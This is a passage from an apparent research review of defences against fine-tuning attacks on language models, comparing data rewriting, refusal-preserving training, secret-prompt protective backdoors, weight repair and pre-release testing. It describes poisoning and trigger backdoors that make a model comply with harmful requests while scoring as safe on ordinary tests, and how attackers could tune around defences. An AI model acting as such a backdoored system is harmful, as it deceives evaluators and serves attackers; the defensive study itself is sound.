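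Even safe documents may not make a model safer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions without retrieval, 7.9% when all the retrieved documents were safe, and 31.5% when at least one was not. In the later study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, safe documents on the question's subject made some models more harmful but not others.

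The effect may differ in size for the rewriter, which is explicitly instructed to remove harm, whereas these models were answering questions. The experiments still show that benign context does not always push a model towards benign output, which the theorem assumes it does. A developer could reduce the risk of contamination by carefully screening the reference collection. This takes less work than screening every new training dataset because the collection can stay the same.

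### Scores after rewriting

Halloran and Bhatt applied four rewriting methods to their dataset of 4,900 book passages and 100 harmful samples. Closed-book rewriting used nearly the same instruction as the open-book method, but without examples. Dynamic prompt rewriting used an existing instruction about security, relevance and consistency with earlier messages. The paraphrasing instruction was only to paraphrase the text. The table gives StrongREJECT scores after fine-tuning on the rewritten data.

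| Model | Open-book | Closed-book | Dynamic prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.9% | 54.1% | 35.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5% | 71.5% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 49.2% | 57.8% | 73.3% |
| Average | 31.1% | 59.8% | 44.4% | 61.9% |

Without any defence, the average score was 69.1%. Open-book rewriting produced the lowest score for every model, but it did not fully undo the attack. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.1% before the attack and 33.4% after the attack and the defence, about sixteen times its original score. Rewriting undid 55% of the rise caused by the attack for Llama-3.1-8B, 57% for Llama-3.2-1B, 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 92% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Qwen models came closer to their original scores partly because they had refused less before the attack.

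Some of the remaining damage may have come from the book passages rather than from harmful content that survived rewriting. Even a perfect filter could not have prevented that part.

Paraphrasing gave the two Llama models no protection, although it cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 41.0% in the paper's backdoor experiments. Paraphrasing can break a backdoor by changing the trigger phrase, but it does not remove the harmful meaning of a request.

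Halloran and Bhatt attribute the advantage over closed-book rewriting to the retrieved samples. The two instructions are otherwise similar, so the comparison supports this explanation, but it doesn't show that the samples need to resemble the text being rewritten. Halloran and Bhatt did not test whether three random benign examples would have worked as well. Wording also had a large effect. Dynamic prompt rewriting, which like closed-book rewriting uses no examples, did better than closed-book rewriting on three of the four models.

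Some retrieved texts may also have been refusals. A rewriter that imitated them would add refusals to the training data, and these would directly counteract the poison. Counting the refusals in the rewritten dataset would show whether this happened.

### Cost and side effects

Halloran and Bhatt timed the defence on a backdoor dataset of 800 samples. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs and testing it took 4.7 minutes on one GPU without a defence and 6.5 minutes with open-book rewriting, an increase of 38.5%. The rewriting took 1.1 minutes, longer than one epoch of training, so the percentage increase would be larger with fewer epochs. At the same speed, rewriting a million samples would take nearly a day on that GPU.

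To look for side effects, the researchers rewrote LIMA, an instruction dataset, fine-tuned the four models on the original and rewritten versions, and compared them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. After open-book rewriting, the average score was the same for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 0.3 and 1.5 points higher for the other models. The paper reports larger gains for some methods. For closed-book rewriting on Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain was 4.9 points; the paper's figure of 8.1 "performance points" is the average relative change in per cent.

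These benchmarks test general ability, not whether the model learned what the data was meant to teach. A company that fine-tunes a model to write contracts in its own wording could lose that wording when another model rephrases every sample. Deleting samples avoids this problem because it leaves the remaining samples unchanged. GradShield's tests also measured performance on the task in the training data, which is a better check for a customer of a fine-tuning service.

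### The missing comparison with a plain filter

In their trigger-less experiment, Halloran and Bhatt compared open-book rewriting only with other rewriting methods. They did not test the obvious alternative of deleting the samples that a moderation filter flags, which leaves harmless samples intact. Their harmful samples were explicit, so a filter such as Llama Guard would probably have caught many of them.

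In the GradShield experiment, Llama Guard reduced the attack success rate for the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 98% to 7%. This result is not comparable to the reduction from 72.0% to 33.4% with rewriting. The GradShield experiment used a dataset with 9% harmful samples instead of 2%, fine-tuned at a fifth of the learning rate for fewer epochs, and scored responses by keyword matching instead of StrongREJECT.

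A fair test would run both defences on the same 5,000 samples, with the same training settings and judge. It should also include a combined defence that deletes flagged samples and rewrites the rest. Rewriting is potentially most useful for harmful samples that a filter misses, because it changes every sample, however harmless it looks. If rewriting the ten samples left over in the earlier example made them harmless, the combination could be worth the extra work even if rewriting alone did worse than filtering.

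## Training and testing methods that preserve refusals

If a filter misses ten harmful samples in a dataset, the model will train on them. Some defences are designed to keep the model refusing despite this training. They act during initial alignment, during fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning.

Who can use a defence depends on the stage at which it applies. The provider of a fine-tuning service runs every stage, so it can change the training objective, the settings and the prompt that the finished model receives. A developer who publishes a model's weights controls only the stages before publication. Anyone can then train the weights with ordinary code, so any protection must already be built into them.

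### Hardening the model before fine-tuning

*Antibody* describes two earlier methods of this kind. RepNoise (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) pushes the model's internal representations of harmful content towards random noise, so that later training can recover less harmful information. TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-learning to keep the model's loss on harmful samples high even after harmful fine-tuning.

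*Antibody*'s own alignment stage tries to make the first harmful updates small. The developer needs a set of refusals and a set of harmful samples. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ be the model's loss on the harmful samples. Its sharpness at the weights $\theta$ is the largest fall in that loss within a distance $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi) \approx \rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|.$$

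The approximation holds for small $\rho$ and shows that low sharpness means a small harmful gradient. Alignment then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}}).$$

Here, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss on refusals. The factor $\lambda_t$ changes at every training step and drops to zero when the ordinary update already reduces sharpness enough. $\theta_{\text{pert}}$ is a copy of the model moved one step in the harmful direction, and the last term trains the model to keep refusing even after that step.

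As in the toy model of refusal, the loss on a harmful sample is steepest when the model refuses firmly. The gradient can be small there only if changing the weights barely changes the model's output scores for harmful requests. This may hold only near the aligned weights, and the objective covers only weights within a distance $\rho$ of them.

In *Antibody*'s main test, the researchers aligned Llama-2-7B themselves and fine-tuned it on 1,000 samples, 80% of them school maths problems and 20% harmful. A moderation model then flagged 23.9% of the responses to 699 harmful requests. Adding only the sharpness term during alignment cut this by a little under half, to 13.0%, and raised maths accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%.

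Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two other alignment-stage methods, Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine shifts the output $h_l$ of each attention layer in the direction that raises the alignment loss fastest, and trains the model to refuse despite the shift:

$$\tilde h_l = h_l + \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}, \qquad g_l = \nabla_{h_l}\mathcal{L}.$$

Booster takes a trial step on a harmful batch and compares the harmful gradient before the step, $g_h$, with the gradient after it, $\tilde g_h$. With $g_s$ as the gradient on refusals under Vaccine's shift, the hybrid updates the model with

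$$g_{\text{final}} = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h).$$

The added term moves the model towards weights where a training step on harmful data has little effect. *Antibody*'s sharpness term reduces to the same rule when $\lambda_t$ is constant. Each hybrid step takes about four forward and backward passes instead of one, but the developer does this extra computation only once.

Akram and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 samples, all harmful. The hybrid then had the lowest score for harmful content on OpenAI's moderation tool (0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine). Booster kept the most refusals (50%), followed by Vaccine (30%) and the hybrid (20%). They describe this as a possible trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals.

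The refusal rates come from five, three and two refusals on a test of ten prompts. When the researchers trained the hybrid again with the same settings, it refused four times instead of two. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may be due to chance, and they had no undefended model for comparison. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether combining the methods helps or how much protection any of them gave.

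### Mixing refusals into the training data

A provider can also add safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, to the customer's dataset. The provider must control the data but doesn't need to change the training algorithm. In *BackdoorAlign* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues measured how many safety examples it takes to protect Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100 harmful samples.

| Safety examples added | Harmful samples as a share of both | Attack success rate |
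|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 33.1% |
| 200 | 33% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 25% | 4.7% |

With 300 refusal examples, the rate fell almost to the original model's 3.3%. These results partly test the idea that the ratio of harmful samples to refusals decides the outcome of trigger-less poisoning. More refusals helped, but not in proportion to their number. The first 11 lowered the rate by 60 percentage points, and the next 89 barely lowered it further. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11 examples only lowered the rate from 75.6% to 60.0%. The rates come from keyword matching, which may distort the exact figures.

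BackdoorAlign gets more out of the same 11 examples by attaching a secret prompt to them. The provider places 150 random tokens, $s$, before the system prompt $s_i$ of each safety example and leaves the customer's data unchanged. With $N$ customer samples and $M-N$ safety examples, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i,u_i)\;-\sum_{i=N+1}^{M}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s\,\|\,s_i,u_i).$$

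The symbol $\|$ joins the two prompts. When the model is in use, the provider silently adds the secret prompt to every conversation. The secret prompt acts as a trigger for refusals, which makes this a protective backdoor. Harmful samples in the customer's data may even strengthen the backdoor, since they train the model to comply only when the secret prompt is absent.

With 11 examples, the method reduced the attack success rate to 3.6% for Llama-2 and 14.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 3.6% rate was for examples that were requests from each of the benchmark's 11 harm categories. When a language model wrote the requests instead, the rate was 20.7%.

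Wang and colleagues also mixed the 100 harmful samples with 1,000 samples of an ordinary task, so about 9% of the training data was harmful. When the task was summarising dialogues, the attack success rate was 72.0% without a defence, 22.6% with plain safety examples and 10.6% with the secret prompt. Fine-tuning on the summaries alone gave a rate of 6.6%. The summary quality score fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46. Results for writing database queries followed a similar pattern.

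The protection works only if the model receives the prompt. Without the prompt, the defended Llama-2 complied with 26.2% of harmful requests instead of 3.6%. The provider must therefore control both the model's training and its use, because someone who had the weights could leave the prompt out.

### Giving risky samples less influence

*Antibody*'s fine-tuning stage uses the aligned model's own tendency to refuse to decide how much each sample should count. For a request $x_i$ with target answer $y_i$ and a standard refusal $y_r$, it computes a score $r_i$ and a weight $w_i$:

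$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(r_j/\tau)}.$$

$B$ is the number of samples in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. If the model assigns a much higher probability to a refusal than to the target answer, the sample gets a low weight.

This example uses a batch of four samples with invented scores and $\tau = 1$. In ordinary training, each sample has a quarter of the influence. The last two columns show what happens if the model drifts during training and assigns a higher probability to the harmful answer than to a refusal.

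| Sample | Score at the start | Weight | Score after drift | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 2 | 41.9% | 2 | 36.6% |
| Harmless B | 2 | 41.9% | 2 | 36.6% |
| Harmless C | 1 | 15.4% | 1 | 13.4% |
| Harmful | −2 | 0.8% | 1 | 13.4% |

At first the harmful sample has about one-thirtieth of its usual influence. But the weights come from the model being trained, so any harmful learning weakens the defence against further harmful learning. The refusal term in *Antibody*'s alignment stage is meant to slow this. In the maths experiment, adding the weights reduced harmful responses from 13.0% to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term reduced them to 1.2%. Maths accuracy ended at 15.1%, still above the undefended model's 10.9%.

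The formula has two weaknesses. First, the weights in a batch always sum to 1, so a batch that contains only harmful samples with similar scores trains the model just as ordinary fine-tuning would. The method therefore needs harmless data to compare against. Second, the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long harmless answer can be much less likely than a one-line refusal and receive a low weight. *Antibody*'s analysis assumes for simplicity that the answers are of similar length.

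*Antibody* reports results for training data that is 5% to 25% harmful, where a batch of 16 examples will almost never be entirely harmful. The defended model's rate of harmful responses stayed between 0.95% and 1.29%, while the undefended model's rose from 10.7% to 27.9%. The method also worked on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The exception was a set of open-ended instructions. After training on it, Llama-2-7B still gave harmful responses to 24.2% of requests. LiSA, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, did better there, with 11.4%.

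Adaptive regularisation, the method of Goel and colleagues, relies on a separate risk score. For each batch, a critic estimates a risk $s_t$ from 0 to 1, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}^{(t)} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{(t)}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. Training therefore pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on risky batches and lets it learn almost freely from harmless ones. The critic can be a small classifier applied to the model's activations on the request, or a language model that grades generated responses. Unlike *Antibody*'s weights, the risk score does not depend on what else is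 in the batch, so a wholly harmful batch still triggers the defence.

Goel and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful samples for 20 epochs. The attack success rate was 96% to 97% without a defence and 1.7% to 9.1% with adaptive regularisation, compared with 0.3% to 8.7% for the original models. They also report testing training data in which 1% to 100% of the samples were harmful, and that performance on instruction-following and school maths remained competitive.

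The critic acts as a soft filter. It shares the main weakness of moderation filters, because the model trains almost normally on any sample the critic wrongly rates as safe. Its advantage over deletion is that wrongly flagging a harmless sample only slows learning from it. The provider must control the loss function and have access to the original model's predictions, but does not need to change the deployed model.

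### Protecting the opening words or the whole refusal

Qi and colleagues' early-token constraint limits how far fine-tuning can change the first five tokens of a response. It treats every sample alike, and the provider only has to change the loss function, without adding a critic or safety examples. In their test, it prevented most of the damage from 100 harmful samples.

Goel and colleagues compared their method, adaptive regularisation, with a baseline called constrained fine-tuning, which appears to be this constraint. The baseline worked almost as well against plain harmful samples but less well against a backdoor. With the trigger present, four of the five models complied with 21% to 46% of harmful requests under constrained fine-tuning, compared with 4% to 18% under adaptive regularisation. The backdoor barely worked on the fifth model even without a defence.

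Tian and colleagues argue that a defence should also protect the rest of the refusal. Their method, SAFEHOLD, uses eight fixed harmful requests that the provider chooses in advance. At every update it adds two terms to the loss on the customer's data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ is the divergence between the current and original models' predictions for the first token of the response, averaged over the eight requests. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$, a form of safety-data mixing, is the average loss on every token of one standard refusal. Because it is also averaged over the eight requests, the refusals together have about as much weight in each update as the one customer sample.

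The researchers fine-tuned five models that can write code on 300 harmful samples from general subjects, for two epochs, and tested them on three benchmarks of malicious-code requests. The table gives averages over the models. The last row shows results on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems.

| Measure | Original | No defence | LiSA | SAFEHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 52.0% | 95.1% | 47.4% | 23.1% |
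| Harmless requests refused | 4.3% | 59.0% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| Programming problems solved | 42.0% | 38.2% | 34.8% | 48.4% |

SAFEHOLD left the models safer than the originals, but the originals already complied with about half of the requests on these benchmarks. The attack success rate was 71.9% with the first-token term alone, 61.7% with that term and just the first word or so of the refusal, and 43.3% with only the full refusal. These results support protecting the whole refusal, at least on requests that the provider supplies. They are weaker evidence against the early-token constraint, which covers five tokens and applies to the customer's own samples.

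Some of these results are hard to interpret. Training on compliant answers made the undefended models refuse 59% of harmless requests, although they complied with nearly all the harmful ones. SAFEHOLD also improved programming even though its training data contained no ordinary programming tasks. The method is sensitive to the weight on the full refusal. Halving it raised the average attack success rate from 23.1% to about 49%, and doubling it raised the rate to about 38%. The chosen weight was the best of the three for all five models on the same benchmarks that the paper reports, so a provider who had to pick a weight in advance might see less protection.

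Every sample in this experiment was harmful. A provider who knew that would reject the job, so strong results on such a dataset matter less than they seem to. It is more useful to test whether a defence blocks a few harmful samples while the model learns from thousands of good ones. *Antibody* and BackdoorAlign tested this directly, but 5% to 25% of their samples were harmful, still well above the 2% in the mixed-data experiments by Bowen and colleagues.

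### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A provider can instead let fine-tuning run normally and repair the model afterward. The simplest repair is another round of safety training, but providers usually avoid this because it is expensive and could weaken the customer's new skill. Other methods edit the weights directly. Safe LoRA projects the fine-tuning update onto directions that the developers consider safe. Antidote removes weights that it identifies as harmful, and SafeMERGE blends selected layers with those of an aligned model.

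Repair acts on the finished model, so the provider can adjust the repair to the damage without predicting the number of epochs or the learning rate the customer's job will use. The provider needs the finished weights and usually an aligned reference model.

Two of these methods did poorly in independent tests. Goel and colleagues found attack success rates of 59% to 64% after repair with Antidote, compared with about 97% without it. Tian and colleagues found that SafeMERGE reduced the average attack success rate from 95.1% to 82.8%. Both attacks used only harmful data, so repair might work better after milder damage. Both groups were also promoting competing methods and may not have tuned the older ones equally well.

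### Testing before release

Whichever defence it uses, the provider can test the finished model before giving a customer access. Trigger-less poisoning is easier to test for because ordinary harmful requests reveal the damage. If a model refuses all 313 StrongREJECT requests, it probably complies with fewer than about 1% of similar requests. (With no failures in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$.) The limit doesn't apply to subjects that the benchmark leaves out, and compliance may rise under a system prompt that the tester did not use.

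The test has to judge complete responses, because Tian and colleagues found that a damaged model may begin to refuse and then supply harmful content. A tester who cuts each response off after one sentence, or only searches it for an apology, would record such a response as a refusal.

Keyword lists can also mislead in the other direction. Akram and colleagues counted harmful words in responses and found that the count fell or stayed the same after the attack, even though refusals dropped from 100% to between 20% and 50%. A proper refusal often names the harm involved, so it can contain more of the listed words than a harmful answer.

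Passing an ordinary safety test is good evidence against trigger-less damage but almost no evidence against a backdoor. Goel and colleagues trained a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B with 150 harmful samples that contained a trigger and 150 refusals of requests that did not. Afterwards, the model complied with 93.3% of harmful requests that contained the trigger but only 3.3% of those without it, down from 17.0% before training. On an ordinary safety test, the poisoned model would have scored as safer than the original.

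Testing can show how much damage a model has suffered, but not whether its training data was poisoned. In the database-query experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model trained on harmful samples with the secret prompt as a defence scored 6.9%, while the model trained on clean data without the defence scored 8.7%. This hardly matters if the provider only wants to release safe models, but it does matter if someone later retrains the model or runs it without the secret prompt. The provider can check what happens without the prompt by testing the model both with and without it.

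### How durable the protection is

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes in the attack or the evaluation can overturn a finding that a defence is robust. Their criticism concerns models with public weights, which attackers can train however they choose.

Results for the same defence vary a great deal between papers. The table compares Vaccine and LiSA in three studies that each used them as baselines for a new method. The figures are averages over the models or tasks in each study.

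| Study | Harmful share | No defence | Vaccine | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody* | 20% | 33.6% | 40.9% | 15.3% |
| Goel and colleagues | 100% | 96.9% | 88.4% | 66.5% |
| Tian and colleagues | 100% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 47.4% |

The studies used different models, test requests and judges, so the figures are comparable only within a row. LiSA cut harmful responses by roughly half in two studies and by less than a third in the other. Vaccine gave almost no protection in any study, and in *Antibody*'s experiments it did worse than no defence. Each paper's new method outperformed these baselines. This could be because the new methods are better, or because researchers tuned their own methods more carefully than the baselines.

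How often a model gives harmful responses depends as much on the strength of the attack as on the defence. In *Antibody*, an undefended model gave harmful responses to only 24% of requests after training on 200 harmful samples among 800 maths problems. The learning rate was 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate in SAFEHOLD's experiments. The Antibody defence kept harmful responses below 10% with up to 100 epochs of training, while they rose sharply under Booster. At a learning rate of 0.0001, however, Antibody's protection also began to weaken noticeably.

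These checks partly answer the durability criticism, but they vary only one setting at a time. An attacker with the weights could vary all the settings at once and keep the most harmful result, as Hossain and colleagues did in their 40-trial searches. The attacker could also design the attack around a known defence. Akram and colleagues list not testing against such an adaptive attacker as a limitation of their experiment.

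The same finding is less worrying for a fine-tuning service, because the provider chooses the learning rate and can keep it within the range where a defence works. The attacker controls the samples and perhaps the number of epochs, but can learn about the defence only by submitting jobs and querying the finished models. The provider can also combine methods, for example by deleting flagged samples, constraining the training and testing the finished model.

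When a model's weights are public, the attacker may or may not control the training. A company that fine-tunes an open model on a dataset someone else has poisoned still controls the loss function, the settings and the final test, so it can use any defence that acts during or after fine-tuning. If the person running the training wants to remove the refusals, the only defence left is the protection built into the weights, and that person can keep training until it fails.
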